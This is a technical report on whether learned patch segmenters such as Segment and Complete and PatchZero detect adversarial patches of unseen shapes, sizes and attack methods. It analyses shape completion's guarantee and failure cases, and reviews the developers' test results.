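# Do learned patch segmenters find adversarial patches of unseen shapes, sizes and attack methods?

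## How a patch segmenter works and what makes a patch unseen

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image whose pixels an attacker has chosen so that a vision model makes mistakes. The attacker can paste the patch in digitally, or print it and put it in front of the camera. Patches began as an attack on image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (Lee and Kolter, 2019) describes a printed sticker from 2017 that made several classifiers report a toaster. An object detector draws boxes around the things it recognizes and gives each box a class and a confidence score. It is harder to attack because the attacker has to spoil many predictions instead of one.

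Some defences try to find the adversarial patch and blank it out before the image reaches the detector. They find it with a patch segmenter, a network trained on examples to label every pixel as patch or not patch. Developers typically create these examples using square patches and a single attack method, but an attacker can use other shapes and methods.

### How a small patch reaches distant objects

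Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *DPatch*, put the toaster sticker into pictures and found that Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, still recognized every object. Faster R-CNN first proposes about 20,000 candidate regions, far more than the sticker could disturb, and then classifies them. Their own patch, DPatch, attacks the positions and classes of the detector's boxes together. A 20×20-pixel DPatch in the top-left corner cut the detector's mAP (its standard accuracy score, defined below) from 75.10% to 0.98%.

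Lee and Kolter found a flaw in this result. DPatch uses colour values outside the range that a real image can hold. When they clipped the colours to that range, DPatch lowered the mAP of YOLOv3, another common detector, only from 55.4% to 39.6%. Their own patch, also limited to valid colours and placed at random positions, lowered it to 13.8%, and the detector missed objects far from the patch, though the printed version's effect weakened with distance.

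Pixels in one corner of a picture can affect the detection of a bicycle on the other side. Each unit in a convolutional network depends only on a region of the input, called its receptive field, but in a deep detector that region can span the whole image. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) explain in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that each added layer widens the field by a fixed amount, while subsampling (for example, keeping only every second position) multiplies it. Pixels near the centre of the field have more influence than those near the edge because they reach the output along more paths. In the networks that Luo and colleagues analysed, influence falls off roughly as a bell curve, which fits the fading with distance in the printed test.

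Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, isolated a patch's effect on the detection of objects it does not touch. They put a 100×100 patch in the corner of 416×416 images, covering under 6% of the area, and kept only images in which it touched no object of the target class. The mAP of YOLOv2 fell from 76.04% to 55.42%. A white square or random noise in the same corner did no harm, so the optimized pattern caused the damage, not the loss of the covered pixels.

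In transformers, the other main type of network, a patch can affect an object elsewhere in the image even more directly. A transformer cuts the image into pieces and, for each piece, computes attention weights that set how much every other piece contributes. In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) optimized patches to increase the weight that pieces all over the image give to the patch. Patches covering 0.5% of the input reduced the mAP of DETR, a transformer detector, to under 3%.

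### From image to mask to blanked pixels

If the patch disrupts predictions far from itself, removing it should restore predictions across the whole image, not only next to the patch. Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) based their defence, *Segment and Complete* (SAC), on this reasoning. SAC is the standard case for the rest of this report.

The input is an image $x$, an array of $H \times W$ pixels with three colour values each, all between 0 and 1. The segmenter $PS_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights, turns $x$ into a map with one number per pixel: the estimated probability that the pixel belongs to a patch. SAC then applies a threshold. Pixels above 0.5 get the value 1 and all others get 0, which gives the predicted patch mask. A further step, shape completion, turns a partial or ragged mask into one meant to cover the whole patch. With the final mask $\hat M$, the defence computes

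$$\hat{x} = x \odot (1 - \hat{M}),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Pixels inside the mask become black, pixels outside it stay as they were, and the detector receives $\hat x$.

A patch pixel with probability 0.51 is blanked, while one with probability 0.49 reaches the detector unchanged, so an attacker only needs to push the probability just below the threshold. Blanking a patch also doesn't recover the objects under it, and it can cause a false detection. Liu and colleagues show a case in which the detector labeled the black block a television.

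The design is attractive because the detector needs no retraining. Older detect-and-remove methods used a property fixed in advance, such as abrupt changes in brightness, to find patches. A learned segmenter's responses depend instead on its training images.

### How SAC's segmenter learns

SAC's developers made their training patches by attacking a detector. Write $h$ for the detector, $y$ for the correct boxes and classes, and $A(x,l,P)$ for image $x$ with patch $P$ at location $l$. The attacker wants the patch that makes the detector's loss $\mathcal L$, its measure of error, as large as possible:

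$$\hat P(x,l) = \arg\max_{\|P\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(h(A(x,l,P)),\, y\big).$$

The attack budget $\epsilon$ caps the change to any single pixel value. SAC's developers set it to 1, which allows any colour.

Nobody can solve this maximization exactly, so they used projected gradient descent (PGD), which improves the patch in small steps:

$$P^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(P^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{P^t}\,\mathcal{L}(h(A(x,l,P^t)),\, y)\big)\Big).$$

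The gradient $\nabla$ gives the direction in which a small change to each colour value in the patch raises the loss. PGD keeps only the sign of that direction and moves every value by the same step $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any value that has left the permitted range back into it. Liu and colleagues used 200 steps of 0.01 in their test attacks, enough for a value to go from 0 to 1 and back. The attack produces a new patch for each image and each location.

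They generated 55,000 patched images in this way for each of two datasets, COCO (everyday photographs) and xView (overhead imagery), and used 50,000 for training and 5,000 for validation. Every patch was a 100×100 square. The segmenter is a U-Net, a convolutional network that compresses an image and then expands it again to give an output for each pixel. Training looks for the weights that minimize

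$$\min_\theta \sum_{x_{adv}} \mathcal{L}_{BCE}\big(PS_\theta(x_{adv}),\, M\big),$$

where $x_{adv}$ runs over the patched images, $M$ is the true mask, and $\mathcal L_{BCE}$ is the binary cross-entropy

$$\mathcal{L}_{BCE}(\hat M, M) = -\sum_{i,j}\Big(M_{ij}\log \hat M_{ij} + (1-M_{ij})\log(1-\hat M_{ij})\Big).$$

In this formula, $\hat M$ is the probability map before the threshold. A patch pixel adds about 0.1 to the loss if the segmenter gives it probability 0.9, and about 2.3 if the segmenter gives it 0.1. During training, the developers replaced each patched image with its clean original 30% of the time, so that the segmenter would also learn not to mark patches in clean images.

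After five epochs (passes through the training set) came one epoch of self adversarial training. Here the patches attack the segmenter itself:

$$\hat P_{s}(x,l) = \arg\max_{\|P\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}_{BCE}\big(PS_\theta(A(x,l,P)),\, M\big),$$

and the weights then adjust to those patches:

$$\min_\theta \Big(\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathcal{L}_{BCE}(PS_\theta(x), M) + (1-\lambda)\, \mathbb{E}_{x,l}\,\mathcal{L}_{BCE}\big(PS_\theta(A(x,l,\hat P_{s}(x,l))), M\big)\Big).$$

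Here $\mathbb E$ denotes an average over images and locations. The term with $\lambda$ covers clean images, where $M$ is zero everywhere, and the other term covers patched images. Liu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.3.

Neither formula contains the detector $h$ or the object labels $y$, so self adversarial training doesn't require running a detector or labeling objects. The only ground truth it needs is the mask, and whoever pastes in a patch already knows its location. The gradient passes only through the segmenter, which is much smaller than a detector. The trained segmenter is also tied less closely to the weaknesses of one detector.

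Liu and colleagues argue that this training strengthens the segmenter's response to any "patch-like" area, and they call the segmenter agnostic to patch shape. This is a fair description of the loss, which scores each pixel separately and does not reward square masks. It is still a hypothesis about the trained weights, because the patches in self adversarial training are all squares generated with PGD. The network could have learned to rely on the straight edges and right angles that every positive example shares, and only tests on other patches can show whether it did.

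### The ways a patch can be unseen

An unseen patch differs from the training patches in at least one stated respect. For SAC's segmenter the main respects are these:

| Respect | Training patches | An unseen patch |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Square | Circle, triangle, outline of a dog |
| Size | 100×100 pixels | 50×50 or 125×125 pixels |
| Attack budget | $\epsilon = 1$, any colour | Small $\epsilon$, a faint change to the picture |
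| Attack algorithm | PGD, a new patch for each image | DPatch, or one patch optimized over many images |
| Appearance | Noise-like | An ordinary-looking picture, a translucent film |
| Number per image | One | Two or three |

The rows are not independent. Liu and colleagues noticed that changing the algorithm changes how a patch looks even at the same budget, with PGD patches less visible than the others they tried. An attacker who uses a generative model to make a naturalistic patch, one that passes for an ordinary picture, changes the algorithm, the appearance and often the shape.

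Outside the laboratory, patches differ from the training patches in several ways at once. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) collects 94 types of patch from 13 attack methods, including circles, rectangles, dogs and cartoon patterns. Each patch is universal, meaning that it is optimized to work on many images at once, and the loss includes an extra term that favours smooth colours. Almost any of them differs from SAC's training patches in several rows of the table. Even a square patch does so once it is printed, because its outline is no longer square when photographed from the side and the lighting shifts its colours. *The Translucent Patch* (Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues, 2020) describes a more extreme case, a see-through patch that sits on the camera lens, away from every object in the scene. It prevented the detection of 42.27%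 of stop signs while detection of other classes stayed near 80%.

If a segmenter misses a naturalistic patch, we cannot tell from the score alone whether the texture, the outline or the size caused the miss. A test that replaces squares with circles, but keeps PGD and the number of patch pixels, covers only one row of the table. Success on that test suggests that the segmenter can handle a new shape, but it is little evidence that the segmenter would find a smooth cartoon on a shirt.

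### The generalization gap

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, give the problem an exact form. They describe a threat model as a rule $N$ that assigns to every image $x$ a set $N(x)$: all the images into which the attacker can turn $x$, with $x$ itself included. The risk of a model $f$ under that threat model is its worst-case loss, averaged over images:

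$$L_N(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \max_{x' \in N(x)} \ell\big(f(x'),\, y\big).$$

Their definition covers attacks of every kind. To apply it to patches, it is simplest to let $f$ be the whole defended system, segmenter and detector together, and $y$ the objects in the scene, since a patch does not change what the right answer is. Let $S(x)$ contain every version of $x$ with a patch from the training threat model, and let $T(x)$ contain all of those plus versions with other shapes, sizes, budgets and so on. The generalization gap across threat models is then

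$$L_T(f) - L_S(f).$$

It cannot be negative, because a maximum over a larger set is at least as large. Dai and colleagues keep it apart from the ordinary gap between training data and new data. With $\hat L_S$ for the risk measured on the training images,

$$L_T(f) - \hat L_S(f) = \big(L_T(f) - L_S(f)\big) + \big(L_S(f) - \hat L_S(f)\big).$$

A larger collection of photographs with square patches would shrink the right-hand bracket. There is no particular reason why it should shrink the other.

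Experimenters cannot try every member of $T(x)$, so the worst loss they find is only a lower bound on the true worst case. In an invented example, patches from the training threat model cause an average worst-case loss of 0.10, circles cause 0.12 and ellipses 0.15. The gap is then at least 0.05, but a triangle or a faint patch that nobody tried might cause a loss of 0.60. A few extra attacks can therefore prove that the gap is large, but not that it is small. Even the 0.05 figure assumes that 0.10 is the true worst case for the training threat model. PGD is a search, and if it missed the worst square, part of the apparent gap comes from underestimating the loss that squares can cause.

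Dai and colleagues prove that, if the loss and final layer are sufficiently smooth, the gap is at most a constant times the variation of the model's internal features. They define this variation as the largest distance between the features of any two images in $T(x)$, averaged over $x$. Computing it would require searching all of $T(x)$, which is too large to test.

### What the scores measure

The most common score is average precision (AP) after defence. A program sorts the detector's boxes for one class by confidence. At each point down the list, it computes the precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and the recall (the share of real objects found so far), then averages the precision over the levels of recall. In AP@0.5, a box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half the total area the two cover. mAP is the mean AP over classes. Liu and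 colleagues report mAP with the same overlap rule on 1,000 test images per dataset, and Zheng and colleagues report AP@0.5 for persons.

Such mAP figures are hard to compare between papers. Without a patch, Lee and Kolter's YOLOv3 model scored 55.4%, 50.3% or 40.9% depending only on the confidence below which they discarded boxes. Saha and colleagues also point out that mAP can fall either because the detector misses real objects or because it reports many false ones at the patch. They removed false boxes at the patch before computing the score because misses are worse for a car that has to notice pedestrians.

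Attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve their aim, so the criterion for success depends on that aim. For patches meant to make the detector report a chosen class, Liu and colleagues count a success when a box of that class has confidence above 0.30 and an overlap score of at least 0.10 with the patch. A hiding attack, which is meant to make the detector miss the object carrying the patch, needs a different criterion.

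Mask IoU is the area that the predicted and true masks share, divided by the area of their union. It doesn't involve the detector. Zheng and colleagues compute it both by pooling the pixels of all images and by averaging the IoUs of individual images. Suppose a segmenter finds 9,000 of the 10,000 pixels of a large patch in one image, misses all 400 pixels of a small patch in another, and marks nothing else. Pooling gives 0.87, while averaging gives 0.45. Large patches dominate the pooled figure, so it can be high even when the segmenter misses small patches completely.

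Among the defences they compared, the one with the best masks did not protect the detector best. This can happen because a mask with a higher IoU can leave more of the patch visible. If a 500×500 image contains a 100×100 patch, and the predicted mask covers all of the patch except a 40×40 corner, the IoU is 8,400/10,000, or 0.84. The visible corner has 1,600 pixels, or 0.64% of the image, which is more than the 0.5% that Lovisotto and colleagues used to disable DETR. A 120×120 mask centred on the same patch has a lower IoU of 10,000/14,400, or 0.69, but covers the whole patch.

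If an attacker optimized a patch as a whole, one corner of it may have little effect by itself. But an adaptive attack optimizes the patch against the defence and the detector together, so the attacker can put the part that fools the detector where the segmenter tends to miss it.

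## What square shape completion guarantees and when it fails

A defender who knows that every patch is square can use the pixels that the segmenter marked to narrow down where the rest of the patch can lie. SAC's second stage, shape completion, relies on this. Liu and colleagues prove that completion covers the whole patch whenever the segmenter's output is close enough to the true mask. The proof is correct, but the guarantee only partly holds for the algorithm that SAC runs, which must also handle unknown patch sizes.

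### The completion rule and its proof

Let $\hat M_{PS}$ be the segmenter's output after the threshold. The Hamming distance $d_H$ between two masks is the number of pixels on which they differ. Suppose first that the patch is a square and that the defender knows its side $s$. Write $M^{s,(i,j)}$ for the mask of an $s \times s$ square with its upper-left corner at row $i$ and column $j$. Completion tries this candidate square at every position and accepts it if

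$$d_H(\hat M_{PS},\, M^{s,(i,j)}) \le \gamma s^2.$$

The tolerance $\gamma$ is a fraction of the patch's area. With $s = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, an accepted square may differ from the output on up to 2,000 pixels. The completed mask $\hat M_{SC}$ contains every pixel of every accepted square.

The guarantee concerns the true mask $M$:

$$\text{if } d_H(\hat M_{PS}, M) \le \gamma s^2, \text{ then } \hat M_{SC} \text{ covers all of } M.$$

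The true patch is an $s \times s$ square, so $M$ is one of the candidates. By assumption, $M$ lies within the tolerance, so completion accepts it. The completed mask contains every accepted square, so it contains $M$ even if we can't tell which accepted square is the real patch.

No smaller mask would give the same guarantee. If a rule left one pixel of an accepted square unmasked, a patch pixel would stay visible whenever that square was the true patch. A defender who sees only the segmenter's output cannot rule this out, because the square is within the tolerance.

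The guarantee's weak point is its assumption that the segmenter's output is close to the true mask. If $\gamma$ is 0.2, for example, the output for a 10,000-pixel patch can differ from the true mask by at most 2,000 pixels. A segmenter that marks only 3,000 of the patch's pixels misses 7,000, so the guarantee doesn't apply. The proof doesn't show that the output will be close enough on a new kind of patch, so this has to be tested for each segmenter.

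### Finding the accepted squares quickly

Comparing every candidate with the output pixel by pixel would be slow, but most of that work is unnecessary. Let $n$ be the number of pixels that the segmenter marked in the whole image, and $k$ the number of those that lie inside a given candidate. The candidate then contains $s^2 - k$ unmarked pixels, and $n - k$ marked pixels lie outside it. These are exactly the pixels on which the two masks differ, so

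$$d_H = (s^2 - k) + (n - k) = s^2 + n - 2k.$$

Since $s^2$ and $n$ are the same at every position, the algorithm only needs $k$. It gets $k$ from a table of cumulative sums, $C(i,j)$, which holds the number of marked pixels in the rectangle from the image's upper-left corner to pixel $(i,j)$. Running totals down the columns and then across the rows fill the whole table. Four entries then give the count inside any square:

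$$k = C(i{+}s{-}1,\, j{+}s{-}1) - C(i{-}1,\, j{+}s{-}1) - C(i{+}s{-}1,\, j{-}1) + C(i{-}1,\, j{-}1).$$

The first term counts everything above and to the left of the square's lower-right corner. The next two terms subtract the regions above the square and to its left. Both subtract the block diagonally above and to the left of the square, so the last term adds it back once.

A 100×100 square fits into a 500×500 image at 160,801 positions. Counting the marked pixels one by one at every position would take about 1.6 billion reads, while using the table would take roughly 640,000.

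To build the completed mask, the algorithm writes a 1 at the upper-left corner of each accepted square and makes a second table of cumulative sums from these corners. A pixel belongs to the mask if at least one of these corners lies in the $s \times s$ block of positions that ends at that pixel. The algorithm checks this with four more lookups. The running time for each size and each value of $\gamma$ is therefore proportional to the number of pixels in the image.

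### Unknown sizes and the search over gamma

A defender rarely knows the patch's side length, so Liu and colleagues use a list of possible lengths: 25, 50, 75, 100 and 125 pixels on COCO, and the same list without 125 on xView. They run the rule once for each length and take the union of the results. The proof still holds if the true length is on the list, because the true patch is then one of the candidates.

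Choosing $\gamma$ is harder. If it is too low, no square comes close enough and completion returns an empty mask. If it is too high, completion accepts many squares that only partly overlap the patch, and also blanks the scene around it. For a 100×100 patch that the segmenter has found perfectly, completion with $\gamma = 0.1$ accepts squares shifted by up to 5 pixels, and the mask has 12,040 pixels, a fifth more than the patch. With $\gamma = 0.5$ on COCO, it also accepts many 125-pixel squares, and the mask is about 170 pixels wide and nearly three times the area of the patch.

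SAC therefore starts with a low value and raises it only when necessary. At step $t$ it uses

$$\gamma_t = 1 - 0.9 \cdot 0.7^{\,t-1},$$

which gives 0.10, 0.37, 0.56, 0.69, 0.78 and so on, up to 0.994 at step 15. The search stops at the first step that accepts any square of any listed size. If step 15 accepts none, SAC assumes that the image contains no patch. The value can never reach 1. An empty output differs from an $s \times s$ square on exactly $s^2$ pixels, so at $\gamma = 1$ completion would accept every square and black out every clean image.

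Liu and colleagues tuned this schedule by trying 48 combinations of settings on 200 xView validation images under adaptive attack. Against 100×100 patches, mAP ranged from 12.1% to 17.9%, and the combination they chose scored 17.5%. The four worst combinations all allowed only five steps and ended with $\gamma$ below 0.7. This suggests that under attack the segmenter's output often differed from every listed square by more than half of the square's area, so a search that stopped early returned nothing. With so few images, differences of about a point may be noise.

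For patches of unknown shape, SAC blanks the union of the segmenter's raw output $\hat M_{PS}$ and the completed mask $\hat M_{SC}$, so every pixel the segmenter marked turns black whatever completion returns. Without the union, SAC blanks only $\hat M_{SC}$. If completion then returns an empty mask, the patch reaches the detector even when the segmenter has found all of it.

### An accepted square must contain more than half of the marked pixels

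The distance formula leads to a limit that Liu and colleagues do not state. Completion accepts a square when $s^2 + n - 2k \le \gamma s^2$, which is the same as

$$2k \ge n + (1-\gamma)s^2.$$

If $\gamma$ is below 1, the last term is positive, so $k$ must be larger than $n/2$. An accepted square therefore contains more than half of the pixels the segmenter marked anywhere in the image.

Any two accepted squares overlap, because two separate squares cannot each contain more than half of the marked pixels. The completed mask is therefore always a single connected block. False marks far from the patch also count against the correct square, because they raise $n$ without raising $k$.

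The number of marked pixels has to fall within a certain range too. A square cannot contain more marked pixels than exist, so $k \le n$, and it cannot contain more than its own area, so $k \le s^2$. Putting each of these into the inequality gives

$$(1-\gamma)s^2 \le n \le (1+\gamma)s^2.$$

The upper end means that completion accepts nothing once the segmenter has marked at least twice the area of the largest candidate.

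The lower end matters for clean images because at step 15 a 25×25 square needs only four marked pixels to be accepted. If the segmenter wrongly marks a single 2×2 spot, completion accepts every 25×25 square that contains the spot and blacks out a 48×48 block. SAC still left mAP on clean images unchanged in the developers' tests, so either such spots are rare or the blocks have little effect on detection.

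### Worked cases

The cases in this table are derived from the published equations. Liu and colleagues did not report experiments on them, and their released code may differ from the equations in details such as how it treats image borders. Each entry is the smallest $d_H/s^2$ that a candidate square of that side length can reach at any position. Completion accepts the candidate once $\gamma$ is at least that large. The table omits candidates with sides of 25 and 50 pixels because their values are above 1 in every row.

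| Pixels the segmenter marked | $s=75$ | $s=100$ | $s=125$ | First accepted at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of a 100×100 square | 0.78 | 0 | 0.36 | Step 1 |
| All of a circle of 10,000 pixels | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.36 | Step 2 |
| All of a 100×100 square turned by 45° | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.39 | Step 2 |
| All of a 20×500 strip | 2.24 | 1.60 | 1.32 | Never |
| All of two distant 100×100 squares | 2.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Never |
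| All of a 177×177 square | 4.57 | 2.13 | 1.01 | Never |
| A 75×75 part of a 100×100 square | 0 | 0.44 | 0.64 | Step 1 |

A circle of 10,000 pixels is about 113 pixels across. At step 2, completion accepts squares 125 pixels wide that contain the whole circle, so the mask covers it. On xView, the largest candidate square is only 100 pixels wide, too small to contain the circle, but completion accepts squares of this size shifted in each direction, and together they cover it.

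On COCO the resulting mask is about 143 pixels across and has roughly twice the area of the circle. Liu and colleagues also noticed in their pictures of non-square patches that the masked region can be larger than the patch. The extra masking does the most harm when the useful part of the scene is close to the patch. *Embodied Active Defense* (2024) reports that in face recognition tests with patches covering 8% of the image, a retrained SAC segmented patches better but was also more likely to mask the eyes and nose, which made the person harder to identify.

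Completion can also mask too little. A 100×100 square turned by 45° is 141 pixels wide and high. The upright 100-pixel candidates pass at step 2 and the search stops there, just before the 125-pixel candidates would pass. The accepted squares reach only about 58 pixels from the centre, while the patch's corners are 71 pixels away. The four tips, about 6% of the patch, therefore stay outside the completed mask. The union with the raw output masks them here because the segmenter found them, but completion would not have filled them in if the segmenter had missed them.

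A 20×500 strip has as many pixels as a 100×100 patch, but a 125-pixel square, the largest used on COCO, can hold only 2,500 of them, a quarter of the total. More generally, if a strip is narrower than 125 pixels and at least 250 pixels long, and the segmenter finds all of it, no square can contain more than half of it. Completion then adds nothing, and the defence depends entirely on the segmenter's raw output.

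If the segmenter finds two equal patches that are far apart, a square around either one contains exactly half of the marked pixels. The ratio is then 1, so completion rejects both squares. With a small imbalance, completion works for only one of the patches. For example, if the segmenter misses 100 pixels of the second patch, a square around the first passes at step 14, but completion leaves the second as the segmenter marked it.

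An attacker could exploit this by adding a decoy. Suppose the segmenter marks only 400 scattered pixels of the real patch but all of a 25×25 decoy. The decoy has 625 of the 1,025 marked pixels, so completion accepts squares around the decoy and none around the patch. This attack is outside SAC's training threat model, which has only one patch per image.

On COCO, completion can cover a fully segmented square patch even when the square is wider than the largest listed size, 125 pixels. If the patch is 176 pixels wide, every 125-pixel square inside it passes at step 13, and together these squares cover the whole patch. If it is 177 pixels wide, it has 31,329 pixels, more than twice the 15,625 in the largest candidate, and completion returns an empty mask even though the segmenter again found the whole patch. On xView, the same failure begins at 142 pixels, while a 141-pixel patch is still fully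 covered.

### How the search weakens the guarantee

In the last row of the table, the patch is square, upright and of a listed size, so it meets every condition on shape. The segmenter marks a 75×75 part of it and nothing else. The output differs from the true mask on 4,375 pixels, or 0.4375 of the patch's area. With a fixed $\gamma$ of 0.44, the theorem would guarantee that completion covers the entire patch.

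The search stops at step 1, because the part of the patch that the segmenter found is a perfect 75-pixel square, which a candidate matches with distance 0. Completion also accepts squares shifted by up to 3 pixels. About 35% of the patch stays visible if the part lies in the middle of the patch, and about 39% if it lies in a corner. The union with the raw output doesn't help, because the completed mask already contains every pixel the segmenter marked.

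This happens because the search selects the square that best fits the output, while the guarantee requires completion to keep every square that could be the patch. A larger patch whose border the segmenter missed can produce the same output as a smaller patch that it found in full. A fixed $\gamma$ large enough to allow for both would cover both, but the search selects the smaller one because it fits at a lower $\gamma$.

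The guarantee still holds for a patch of a listed size if the number of wrong pixels in the segmenter's output is at most 10% of the patch's area, or 1,000 pixels for a 100×100 patch. The search always begins at 0.10, so such a patch passes at step 1, and completion covers it even if other candidates also pass. Above 10%, the guarantee holds only if no other candidate passes at an earlier step than the true patch.

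A segmenter is unlikely to return a perfect 75×75 square, and imperfections help to some extent. If a fifth of the pixels in that square are missing at random, no candidate square passes at step 1. Step 2 accepts 75-pixel squares with larger shifts, and about 22% to 33% of the patch stays visible. The true patch would have needed a $\gamma$ of 0.55, which the search still does not reach.

The published adaptive attacks provide little evidence about how often an attacker could cause such an early stop. PGD needs gradients, and completion contains yes-or-no steps that have none, so Liu and colleagues used smooth approximations. Their main attack approximated the acceptance test but not the search over $\gamma$. They also tried approximating the search, but this made the attack weaker in most settings, which shows that one approximate gradient was a poor guide. An attacker could instead aim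 directly for an output that fills a smaller listed square, but they do not report such an attack.

### Which segmentation errors completion repairs

The position of the missed pixels can matter more than their number. Suppose the segmenter marks 400 of the 10,000 pixels in a 100×100 patch, spread evenly over it, and nothing elsewhere. The ratio for the true patch is 0.96. No smaller square contains enough marked pixels to pass earlier, and larger squares contain too many unmarked ones. The true patch passes at step 10, so completion covers the whole patch even though the segmenter marked only 4% of it.

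If the same 400 pixels form a solid 20×20 block, a 25×25 square around it has a ratio of 0.36 and passes at step 2. The completed mask is 30×30 pixels, which leaves at least 91% of the patch visible. Completion relies on the marked pixels to indicate the square's extent, but a solid fragment does not indicate how far the patch continues beyond it.

When Liu and colleagues optimized patches against their defence, the noise was spread over the whole square without completion but was more structured with it. Scattered gaps in the segmenter's output are of little use to an attacker if completion closes them, which may be why the optimization produced a different pattern. This is a guess, because they published example images but no measurements of the segmenter's outputs on these patches.

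Recovering a patch from scattered pixels also requires the segmenter to mark few pixels outside the patch. In the example with 400 scattered marks, about 340 false marks, or 0.14% of a 500×500 image, are enough to keep the true patch from passing even at step 15. A fully segmented patch can still pass with almost 10,000 false marks, so completion is most sensitive to false marks when the segmenter responds weakly to the patch.

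Completion is therefore suited to holes and ragged edges in a single compact patch whose size is on or near the list. It added between 2.1 and 6.7 points of mAP under adaptive attack with the developers' square test patches, which were of this kind. It may still cover patches of other shapes, as with the circle, but the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

Shape completion cannot help with a patch the segmenter does not respond to. If the segmenter marks no pixels, then $n$ and $k$ are both 0 and every candidate has a ratio of exactly 1, whatever its size and position. The search runs through all 15 steps without accepting a square, and SAC treats the image as clean. Taking the union with the raw output doesn't help, because that output is also empty. A square, upright 100×100 patch with an unfamiliar texture can therefore reach the detector untouched, even though it has exactly the shape and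 size that completion assumes.

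## Tests by the developers of patch segmenters

Shape completion can repair a mask only if the segmenter responds to the patch, and whether it responds to an unfamiliar patch has to be tested. SAC's developers tested it on new sizes, shapes, budgets and attack algorithms, and it kept much of its protection in every test. But most of the patches closely resembled the training squares. Tests of two later segmenters, PatchZero and RADAP, add evidence that SAC's tests lack.

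### Unseen sizes

Liu and colleagues used 1,000 test images per dataset and placed one patch at a random position in each. They ran every test three times with new positions and averaged the mAP. The detector was Faster R-CNN, and each attack took 200 steps.

Liu and colleagues used a straight-through estimator at SAC's thresholds to give the adaptive attacker gradients. SAC processes the image as usual, but the attacker computes gradients as if each threshold's output equaled its input, so the gradient passes through unchanged.

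The segmenter had trained only on 100-pixel squares. Without a patch, mAP was 49.0% on COCO and 27.2% on xView, with or without SAC.

| Dataset | Side of patch (pixels) | No defence | SAC, attack on detector only | SAC, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 75 | 19.8 | 45.7 | 43.6 |
| COCO | 100 | 14.4 | 45.0 | 44.0 |
| COCO | 125 | 9.9 | 40.7 | 39.2 |
| xView | 50 | 8.4 | 25.3 | 24.4 |
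| xView | 75 | 7.1 | 23.6 | 23.0 |
| xView | 100 | 5.3 | 23.2 | 22.1 |

Under adaptive attack on COCO, SAC recovered about 82% of the mAP lost to a 75-pixel patch, 86% at 100 pixels and 75% at 125 pixels. Simpler defences did much worse once the attacker took them into account. JPEG compression, which can remove fine noise, scored 37.2% against ordinary 100-pixel patches on COCO but only 18.0% against adaptive ones.

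A larger black square hides more of the scene even if the mask is perfect, so the score could be lower at 125 pixels even if the segmenter had no trouble with larger patches. Liu and colleagues did not run the detector with the true masks, a test that would have separated the two effects.

*PatchZero* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) did make this comparison for its own segmenter. PatchZero fills the masked pixels with the dataset's average colour instead of black. It widens the mask by a few pixels but has no shape completion. On PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs, 120×120 patches lowered AP@0.5 from 76.4% to 10.9%. Blanking them with the true masks brought it back to 68.8%. PatchZero's own masks gave 66.1% when the attack ignored the segmenter and 60.0% when it was adaptive. Hiding part of the scene therefore lowered AP@0.5 by 7.6 points, while segmentation errors lowered it by a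 further 2.7 points under the ordinary attack and 8.8 under the adaptive one. SAC's loss at 125 pixels could also come mostly from hiding part of the scene.

Small segmentation errors can still lower a classifier's accuracy. Xu and colleagues also tested PatchZero on an image classifier for overhead pictures, with patches covering 9% of the image. Under an ordinary attack, the segmenter found 99.8% of the patch pixels and the classifier's accuracy was 85.0%. Under an adaptive attack, these figures fell to 98.8% and 76.4%. With the true masks, accuracy was 87.2%. The missed pixels tended to lie at the border of the patch.

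Weak evidence suggests that SAC's segmenter does best at the patch size it trained on, 100 pixels. A 75-pixel patch hides less of the image, so SAC should score higher against it than against a 100-pixel patch. On COCO it did when the attack ignored the segmenter (45.7% vs. 45.0%), but not under adaptive attack (43.6% vs. 44.0%). The standard deviations over the three runs were 0.9 and 0.3 points, so the lower score under adaptive attack may be noise.

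The sizes also suit shape completion unusually well, because every side length in the table matches a candidate square for its dataset. Liu and colleagues report no results for side lengths between two candidates, such as 60 pixels, or far above the largest candidate, where completion returns an empty mask.

### What each part of SAC contributes

To separate the effects of SAC's parts, Liu and colleagues added them one at a time and repeated the adaptive attack with square patches. The entries are mAP in percent.

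| Version | COCO 75 | COCO 100 | COCO 125 | xView 50 | xView 75 | xView 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 19.8 | 14.4 | 9.9 | 8.4 | 7.1 | 5.3 |
| Segmenter trained on attacks against the detector | 23.3 | 18.7 | 13.1 | 16.8 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| With self adversarial training | 41.5 | 40.5 | 36.6 | 20.6 | 17.6 | 15.4 |
| With shape completion as well | 43.6 | 44.0 | 39.2 | 24.4 | 23.0 | 22.1 |

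On COCO, self adversarial training adds 18 to 24 points, while completion adds only 2 to 4. On xView, it adds about 4 points and completion adds 4 to 7.

The attacker in this test also optimizes against the segmenter, so the low scores in the second row mean that square patches were easy to hide from the basic segmenter, not that it failed to learn what they look like. Most of SAC's protection on COCO thus comes from making the segmenter harder to fool. This is different from recognizing new kinds of patch, although one might help with the other.

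All the patches in this comparison were squares, so we can't tell from it how much either part contributes against a circle or a triangle. On xView, completion accounts for 6.7 of the 16.8 points that SAC gains against 100-pixel squares, and SAC could lose much of that 6.7-point gain against a patch that no square fits.

### Unseen shapes

For the shape test, Liu and colleagues used rectangles, circles, diamonds, triangles and ellipses, each with about as many pixels as one of the test squares. This is good design, since otherwise a change in shape would also change how much of the image the attacker controls. The attacks were again adaptive, and SAC blanked every pixel in either the segmenter's raw output or the completed mask.

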